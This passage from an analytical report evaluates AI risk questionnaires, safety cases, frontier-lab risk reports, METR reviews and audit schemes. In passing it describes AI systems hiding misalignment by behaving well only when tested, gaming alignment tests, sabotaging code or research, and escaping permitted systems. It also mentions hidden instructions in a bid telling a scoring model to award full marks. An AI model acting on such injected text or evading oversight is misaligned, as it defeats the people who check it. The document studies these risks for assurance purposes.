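As evidence of public interest in the framework, Lee and colleagues also report that more than 1,000 people downloaded the report and around 100 downloaded the toolkit in the first week. These figures don't show how many investors used the framework to assess a company, or whether doing so changed an investment. Investors could later check whether companies with good answers had fewer AI incidents, as insurers do with cyber claims, though 28 companies would be too few for a clear result.

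### How the Carnegie Mellon assessment works

Kim and colleagues designed an assessment for outside experts to carry out, in which the lowest grade determines the rating. The assessor first identifies who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the people the system affects. One person may fill several roles.

A responsibility matrix has a row for each role and a column for each stage of the system's life. In each cell, the assessor records how much responsibility that role has at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank in their template because the right entries depend on the system. For the discharge-letter assistant, an empty cell for doctors in the first stage would mean nobody had asked them whether they wanted help with letters.

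The matrix helps the assessor decide what to ask each person. Everyone gets some general questions, including how they would change what the team did at a given stage. The assessor might then ask a leader what alternatives to AI the organisation considered, a deployer how the team would know when to go back to an earlier model, and an end-user how they use the model's output to make a decision.

The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents. Grades for how the team worked are based on the interviews, and grades for the results on the collected material. A maturity matrix describes each grade for each of 41 topics. For example, a team that has considered some ways to respond if its model causes harm, but hasn't considered switching the model off, is graded "basic", one level above "lagging". The final report follows the format of an accountant's opinion.

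None of the 41 topics is specifically about security, although the interview questions for leaders include one about data breaches. An assessor could apply the whole method to the discharge-letter assistant without learning that the company had never tested it with hidden instructions.

### Two pilots, run by the designers

Two of the researchers tried the method on a real system at each of two large organisations. One was a private company that had built a tool to label business documents with standard tags, where they interviewed four employees. The other was a public agency that was testing a model to help allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people, including three end-users. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

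The company's tool had failed before the researchers arrived. According to a leader on the project, the business wanted "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", and it went ahead with little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team hadn't properly consulted the employees who were supposed to use it. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool did badly in testing, and the company never deployed it.

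At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people who needed housing but could not get concrete information. Three teams had worked on the model, and the end-user found it hard to remember decisions from the early stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that organisations with limited resources should prioritise assessing the first stage over later ones, before money has been spent on the system and people have left.

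These are important problems, and a test of model accuracy alone would probably have missed them. It is less clear how much the method helped to find them. The company already knew that its tool had failed, and the designer might have given the same explanation in an ordinary conversation. To show that the matrices help, the researchers would need to compare their results with those of an experienced interviewer who had no matrices. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the problems resemble those in earlier research.

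The housing agency pilot is a better test than the first pilot, which took place at a company. In the first pilot, the researchers interviewed the company's staff, used what they learned to write the maturity matrix, and then applied the matrix to the same company. A matrix based partly on a system's problems is likely to detect those problems. The researchers also filled gaps in the interview questions after the first pilot, before starting the housing one.

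Neither pilot tested the half of the method that grades results. The researchers didn't collect the data, performance figures or documentation needed for this, so they couldn't check what people told them against the records. Under a strict reading of their own rules, both systems would have received the lowest overall rating because of inadequate access. The pilots' findings describe problems but don't include ratings, so they provide no evidence on whether the method's ratings are accurate.

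The case studies also provide little evidence on whether assessors agree with each other. Two researchers separately analysed 3 of the 17 interview transcripts from the pilots and the later expert interviews. They largely agreed on the main themes, and one of them analysed the rest. But agreeing on a theme, such as poor communication, is easier than agreeing on whether a team should score a 2 or a 3.

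The designers ran the pilots themselves, so they also knew what each question was meant to find. An outsider working from the written instructions might miss more. The research received funding from NIST, the US standards agency, and from a Carnegie Mellon centre sponsored by PwC. PwC is an accounting firm that sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in methods like this one.

### What six experts thought

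Kim and colleagues then interviewed six people with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. Three had worked at large financial companies, two were lawyers at car companies and one was a director of a non-profit. The researchers found them through their own contacts and through recommendations, so the group may have been more sympathetic than average. The interviewees gave their opinions after seeing a presentation of about ten minutes, without using the method themselves.

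Most considered the method comprehensive and expected experienced assessors to learn it easily. Two thought that assessors would make few mistakes or could recover from them, while three expected errors from differences in skill, inconsistent judgements or missing information. One of the three warned that errors could have "quite severe" consequences for a high-risk system.

Several comments would matter to the hospital. One expert found the method less applicable to general-purpose AI, and others wanted changes for companies that build on somebody else's model, as the discharge-letter company might. An end-user in the housing pilot doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions, and the pilots included no one from that group.

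The strongest objection, about incentives, came from one of the lawyers, who couldn't "fathom any organization that I worked with" agreeing to an outside assessment, because internal teams know the business and the system better. If that attitude is common, researchers will mostly get to study unusually open companies, and the results may not apply to others.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence, which comes from two pilots and six interviews, exploratory. They say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study lasting years, in which some organisations followed the recommendations and others carried on as before. Still, most tools for responsible AI have less evidence than this. An earlier review they cite found that about two-thirds had no evidence, not even suggestive evidence, that they were usable or effective.

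### Four European courts

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), part of the Council of Europe, has a 29-question self-assessment tool for AI in courts. It covers fundamental rights, discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and users' control over the system. Four judicial institutions tried it in 2024, and *Rapport premiere utilisation de l'outil d'auto-evaluation des systemes d'IA* (Quiniou, 2025) reviews the results for CEPEJ.

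| Country | What the AI system does | Something the answers revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Turns speech into text | It can make mistakes, and users receive a warning about this |
| Estonia | Transcribes court hearings | Nobody had audited the model for bias, though staff knew it might misunderstand some dialects |
| France | Removes identifying details from published judgments | It had been worse at hiding places outside France, and staff had corrected this |
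| Italy | Allocates criminal cases | Internal and outside audits had found no bias |

The respondents had little trouble using the tool. They suggested clearer wording for only two questions, one about whether trade secrets could prevent an audit of the system. However, CEPEJ held several meetings to help them answer, so the trial doesn't show how well a court would manage alone.

All four institutions reported that some questions didn't suit a low-risk system like theirs. Quiniou takes this as a sign that the tool is useful for high-risk systems, such as software that predicts the outcome of a court case. It may be, but nobody tried it on a high-risk system, and questions that are irrelevant to transcription won't necessarily be good questions about predicting judgments.

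It is unclear whether the tool uncovered anything new. CEPEJ recommends using it when a court is writing its requirements or choosing software, but these four systems were already in use or on their way into use, and their teams had also done other checks. The French staff said the questions matched ones they had already asked themselves. This suggests the questions are well chosen, but it also means the French trial gives little evidence that they reveal problems a careful team would overlook.

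The institutions supplied the answers themselves, and the review doesn't describe any independent tests of them. In Estonia, for instance, the respondent said that "many security solutions" protected personal data and that there was no third-party provider, although a contractor had built the system. The answer could still be accurate if the contractor no longer has access, but an outside assessor would want to know whether it does. On CDDO's scale for answer quality, "many security solutions" would probably score a 1.

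The French system also shows how much a description can leave out. The court expects to receive 3 to 5 million decisions a year once the project is fully running. If the software and staff together failed to hide someone's identity in 1 decision in 10,000, there would be 300 to 500 failures a year. The review mentions a second algorithm that flags doubtful cases for staff to check, but it gives no error rate.

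Quiniou proposes separating the questions more clearly by risk or type of use, and CEPEJ's AI advisers suggested an online form that skips irrelevant ones. These changes would make the tool quicker to use. CEPEJ could test whether the tool detects problems by giving it to a court about to buy a high-risk system and comparing the answers with the results of an independent audit.

### Looking for a test of both safety and security

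The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI combines safety and security in one of its seven requirements, technical robustness and safety. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) proposes a way to score it. The method draws a network of components and spreads trust through it with PageRank and TrustRank, two algorithms for ranking web pages. In the worked example, the score for resilience to attack ranges from 0 to about 0.1, depending on the algorithm and on which components the assessor trusts at the start. Because the example is hypothetical, it can't show which score is right.

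There seems to be no published question grid for both safety and security that includes case studies or a comparison with safety cases. The closest is *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which covers only security. It excludes accidental failures on the grounds that they need a different kind of assessment.

This framework replaces people's answers with material that anyone can inspect, such as the files in a software project. It then applies fixed rules, aligned with the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, to produce a security assessment. The researchers tried it on five open-source AI projects, using one fixed version of each project's files so that others could repeat the assessment exactly.

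Two assessors who apply the same rules to the same files should always agree on the result, but a rule that misses a dangerous weakness will miss it every time. The researchers also verified the assessment procedure mathematically. This kind of proof can show that the procedure follows its specification, but not that the specification identifies insecure systems. Evidence from real attacks would help to test that. A hospital could use the method on the discharge-letter assistant only if the company let it inspect the files.

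*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether companies follow the many AI security standards that now exist. Organisations that use another company's AI also can't reliably assess that company's security.

Technical testing has had a larger trial. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Singapore agency that launched AI Verify, draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested AI in real use. A similar pilot could also test questionnaires with little extra work, by having each company fill one in before the tests began. Researchers could then see whether companies that gave good answers also got good test results, which none of the trials above attempted.

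### A safety case for scoring bids

Safety cases for AI also have case studies. Lee and colleagues, for example, illustrated their safety-case patterns with a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two officials who score bids for government contracts.

The model received each bid along with the scoring rules and policy documents. The team mainly measured its agreement with the officials, so they sensibly chose not to train it on past decisions. A model that had learned to copy the officials would agree with them more often without necessarily judging the bids any better.

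The safety case claims that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Its evidence is an inconsistency rate of 2.8% with the AI on 200 synthetic bids, compared with 3.0% for two humans.

The figures support only a small part of that claim. Lee and colleagues define the risk as a combination of nine things, including security, privacy and fairness, but the figures measure only inconsistency. For example, a bidder has an obvious reason to hide text in its bid telling the model to award full marks, and the inconsistency rate doesn't show whether that would work.

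The case study also compares the 5% limit with the 2.8% rate itself, whereas the pattern applies the limit to the difference between the two rates. That is a stricter test, and 200 bids may be too few to show that the rate passes. If each bid counts once, a rate of about 3% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%, so the true rate could be above the limit. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that it is below the limit. That could be right if each bid has several scores that vary independently, but they don't explain how they counted.

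### Have safety cases been tested any better?

The evidence for AI safety cases isn't much stronger. Safety cases have a longer history in other industries, but Buhl and colleagues report criticism that they can give a false sense of assurance. Feakins and colleagues built on existing examples for the most advanced AI models, which they describe as theoretical sketches. Several of the earlier works they list have "sketch", "template" or "example" in the title.

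People have also written safety cases for more specialised AI. The review by Lee and colleagues includes studies on deploying AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis and on a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. These examples are evidence that people can write safety cases for AI, which is the first of the four tests. They don't show that the safety cases made the products safer.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model lacks the ability to work secretly against its developers. The reviewers looked for documents that engineers in other dangerous industries would expect. They found no definition of the system, no target for acceptable risk and no numerical summary of the remaining risk. DeepMind had identified three ways a model might do damage, by sabotaging code, research or decisions,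 but had assessed them informally.

Outsiders could therefore point to specific omissions in a written argument, which the questionnaire trials didn't show they could do. But an omission from the document doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous. The result also supports critics who say good safety cases are difficult to write, since DeepMind has far more expertise than most companies and still left things out.

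None of these studies shows that safety cases give accurate conclusions or prevent accidents. But safety cases are easier to test than questionnaires because they can contain claims that later evidence could disprove. Under the discharge-letter company's claim, a hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year should expect fewer than five wrong doses a year from the assistant. If it found 15, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation. A questionnaire rating of 3 for dose testing doesn't correspond to any number of errors, so the hospital couldn't test it this way.

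No study seems to have compared the two methods directly on the same AI system, so there is no experimental basis for saying that either finds more problems. Such a comparison would be fairly cheap. Two teams could assess the same product, one with a questionnaire and one by writing a safety case. Suppose the questionnaire team found 12 problems and the safety-case team found 10, with 6 in common. The safety-case team would have found half of the questionnaire team's problems, so it might also have found about half of all the problems, which would make the total about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about 4 would remain undiscovered. That is probably an underestimate, because both teams are likely to find the obvious problems and miss the obscure ones.

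| Study | Design | Sample | Checks on answers | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, research projects | Two rounds of interviews; assessors rated the risks | 8 projects at one organisation | Follow-up interviews with the same teams | The questions can bring overlooked risks to light |
| Lee and colleagues, investors' version | Company interviews and workshops with investors | 28 companies | Measures of quality and instructions for judging answers; no reported comparison with company records | Investors can use a shorter version |
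| Kim and colleagues | Pilots run by the method's designers, then expert opinions | 2 systems, 11 people interviewed; 6 experts | Interviews with several people per system; no data or documents | Interviews across roles can reveal organisational problems |
| Quiniou | Self-assessment with help from CEPEJ | 4 low-risk court systems | No independent tests described | Court staff can answer the questions with help |
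| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | Fixed rules applied to project files | 5 open-source projects | Direct inspection of the files | Others can repeat a security assessment exactly |
| Lee and colleagues, bid scoring | Safety case comparing AI and human reviewers | 200 synthetic bids | Statistical comparison, with no correct scores to check against | Similar consistency on these bids |
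| *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* | Outside review of a developer's safety case | 1 safety case | Comparison with the documents expected in other dangerous industries | Outsiders can find specific omissions in a written argument |

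## How are questionnaires and safety cases used for the most capable AI models?

The hypothetical discharge-letter assistant does one job on six wards, and a doctor checks every draft. The general-purpose language model it is built on may also write software, answer legal questions and carry out tasks online for millions of people. The model's developer has to decide whether the model is safe enough for all these uses, and probably doesn't know about its use on the six wards.

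### Why a general-purpose model is harder to assess

The discharge-letter company could test 3,000 drafts because it knew what a draft was and what made one wrong, but nobody can draw a fair sample of everything people will do with a general-purpose model. This variety of uses is also a problem for questionnaires, because a developer can't give one answer to "How do you check the outputs?" when a doctor checks some of them and nobody checks the rest.

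The models also improve so fast that tests stop being useful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a 186-page report on their risks in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best tests of whether AI could automate research had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to reveal much.

The lack of past failures is probably the hardest problem. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power learned a lot from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that this may not work for AI, because some possible harms, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, could be irreversible. A record without disasters is also weak evidence about rare ones. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 drafts, ten weeks without a catastrophe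 would rule out only a weekly chance above 26%, at 95% confidence. Unlike a faulty aircraft part, a model might also hide its abilities during a test.

### Grading company policies

Outsiders who wanted to judge AI developers started with the developers' safety frameworks, which they could read. A safety framework is a company's policy on catastrophic risks. It covers how the company will look for these risks, which risks call for which safeguards, and who decides.

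*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading companies' safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, at a time when only four companies had published one. The first criterion, credibility, is how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. Another, compliance, is how likely the company is to follow it. The other five are robustness to uncertainty, feasibility, the power of the staff who carry out the framework, transparency and outside scrutiny. To judge credibility, graders would look for a clear causal path from the company's measures to an acceptable level of risk, which is close to looking for a safety case.

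Some criteria conflict. For example, a company that promises very little can easily keep its promises, which raises its grade for feasibility but lowers its grade for credibility. Alaga and colleagues weighted all seven criteria equally, though they accepted that the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. They also warned that graders might score inconsistently and struggle to tell six grades apart. They published only sample grades, not ratings of real companies.

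In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and published a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
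|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying its competitors. Copying would help least with risk analysis, where no company does well. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks, which fixed lists of questions also tend to miss.

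These are ratings of documents, so they don't show whether a company's models are dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may not do what its framework promises, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also scored companies against an ideal from an earlier paper led by a team member, Siméon Campos, so a different group might have chosen different criteria.

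The scores are a year old, and companies rewrite their frameworks. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for abandoning commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Flexible wording can also help a company legally. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a clause saying only that the company "may consider" a pause would be very hard to violate.

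### Questions about what companies do

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a voluntary questionnaire on how developers of advanced AI follow a code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Developers have been able to submit answers since February 2025. The questions come under seven headings, which include identifying risks, information security, incident management and ways to label AI-generated content. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers without grading them.

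The answers mainly describe the organisation. A developer might truthfully report that it tests its models against hidden instructions, but the discharge-letter company still wouldn't know how often the model it licenses obeys one. Free text also makes it easy for a developer to write three pages about its best safety project and one sentence about its worst gap. But the answers are public, so employees and customers can object to false ones, as they can with the Cloud Security Alliance's registry.

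A questionnaire can also cover a single model. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, used one to assess how capable Claude Mythos 5.1 was at AI research. Its main evidence, listed in a September summary (METR, 2026), included Anthropic's answers about the model's capabilities and "control factors", the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a small number of tests itself.

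This is a sensible use of a questionnaire because the evaluators could compare the answers with test scores and what they knew about earlier models. But most of the evidence about the new model came from Anthropic, its developer. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

### Arguments for regulators

Some frameworks also call for safety cases. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for instance, provides for a safety case review before the company launches a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for the most capable models typically use three kinds of argument:

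- Inability: the model can't do the harm.
- Control: safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it.
- Alignment: the model is unlikely to try.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers submit this kind of reasoning to a regulator. In addition to its rules for high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", such as helping people make biological weapons. Developers can sign the code to show that they meet these duties. Those that sign must send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a model report for each such model.

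In the model report, the developer describes the model, documents how it assessed and reduced the risks, and justifies its decision to accept the remaining risks. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For a model that can't yet plan a cyberattack alone, one such condition might be the release of new software that lets it work unattended for days. To take this requirement seriously, the developer has to look for defeaters in its own argument.

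A model report is therefore much closer to a safety case than the OECD's questionnaire is, and it covers a particular model. Its weak point is likely to be the acceptable level of risk, which the developer defines in its framework. All 12 companies scored badly on defining it. The public also can't read most of the reasoning, because the code doesn't require developers to publish the full report.

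### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes much of its safety argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the company's pilot report as practice for possible future obligations. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The company released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

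Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report, has a long section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, and they include all three kinds of argument:

- Inability: the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly (claim 1).
- Alignment: severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely (claim 3).
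- Control: safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations (claim 5).

Claim 7, that the company has thought of enough threats, does the job of a completeness argument in an ordinary safety case.

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four sub-claims, which concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. In each sub-claim, Anthropic calls hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but it concludes from all four together that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

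That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are independent. Suppose the probability of severe misalignment starts at 50%, and each kind of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent kinds would divide the odds by 81, leaving a probability of about 1.2%. If all four had the same flaw and together provided only as much evidence as one, the probability would be 25%.

It is quite possible that this year's assessment and last year's share a flaw. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could therefore look safe in both assessments. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which is odd evidence because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

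Repeating the exercise does reveal problems. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post on the August report. It also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. A company that had only answered "yes" to a question about classifiers would have had the same gap, but nobody could have traced which conclusions depended on the classifiers.

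### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities (the inability argument), and much less on safeguards or alignment training.

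This makes their agreement less reassuring than it sounds, because an inability argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and the company would then need strong control and alignment arguments. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

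The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after seeing Anthropic's comments.

METR had reached similar verdicts before. In a March review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several sub-claims weak. The reviewers were more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. In a review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR again agreed with the conclusion but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

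Buhl and colleagues describe a burden of proof for safety cases under which an argument fails if it doesn't establish its conclusion, even if the reviewer believes the conclusion for other reasons. METR was giving an opinion, so nothing happened when the argument fell short. It is also hard to tell how good METR's own judgement is, because the absence of a catastrophe is almost as consistent with a moderate risk as with a very low one.

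In November, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

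Unlike the October reviewers, who saw little but could publish everything they wrote, the November reviewers saw a lot and had to leave out their best evidence. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. But outsiders are no better able to check the reasoning than before, and have to trust the reviewer instead of the company.

### How much confidence can an audit give?

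In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far people can rely on an audit. Auditors at every level would check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with standards. At higher levels, they would have more access and would take less on trust.

| Level | Access and evidence | Confidence it supports | Status |
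|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the evidence comes from the company, and mostly concerns a particular system | Limited, because the conclusions depend heavily on the company's honesty | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a view of risks across the company | Moderate, and no longer only about one system | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
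| AAL-3 | Auditors check more of what they would otherwise assume | High, though serious deception is still possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fullest access and the fewest assumptions | Auditors can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its staff do with unreleased models. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the monitoring policy and a summary of the results. At AAL-2, the auditor might also examine the logs and interview engineers. To reach AAL-4, auditors would have to be sure that the company wasn't running another copy of the model on computers it hadn't mentioned, and nobody yet has a practical way to do that.

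The level describes the audit rather than the developer, so a high level doesn't mean the developer did well. An auditor with excellent access could become very confident that the developer's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole organisation, because models can do damage inside a company before any customer uses them. They want each finding to state its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one stops being true, since an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, if an auditor approved the model behind the discharge-letter assistant assuming it couldn't browse the internet, the approval would end the day the developer added browsing.

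### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation.

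The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced dates agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
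| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

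The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so an auditor who started work on 31 December might have no agreed minimum to check the controls against. The White House describes the standards as "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, the auditor will check each company against criteria the company set itself, as under ISO/IEC 42001.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could test part of that by giving a model a task and a tempting route out of its permitted systems. Someone would still have to decide how many escapes in 1,000 attempts are too many.

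### Who should audit, and against what?

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026), "Who audits the AI auditors?" The concern is reasonable, since a company that can hire any auditor has an obvious reason to choose a friendly one. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would probably gain business if the accord required accredited auditors.

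Unlike a typical auditor, METR was unpaid under its agreement with Anthropic for the Mythos 5.1 assessment, which removes the most familiar conflict of interest. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access, much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access.

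Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

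The point about authority is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor over a harsh report, but an evaluator who depends on a company's permission has to consider whether such a report would jeopardize next year's access. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to judge. A month after Gyges wrote, METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, which a captured reviewer would be less likely to do. But METR also endorsed the company's conclusion, and most people may remember that instead.

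Brundage and colleagues propose several protections, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one for American accounting firms. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would partly answer Desai's question. Many contributors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and some of these organisations stand to gain work if governments adopt the proposals.

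Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them.

Anthropic's eight claims are a partial exception, since reviewers could identify which ones were weak. An auditor can't directly observe whether hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", but can check narrower claims, such as what share of the company's internal model use its monitors cover and how many planted sabotage attempts they catch. If the standards due in January set limits for measures like these, two independent auditors should reach similar conclusions about the same company. Auditors could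 easily disagree if the standards require only "appropriate" monitoring, and the company could then hire whichever one it preferred.
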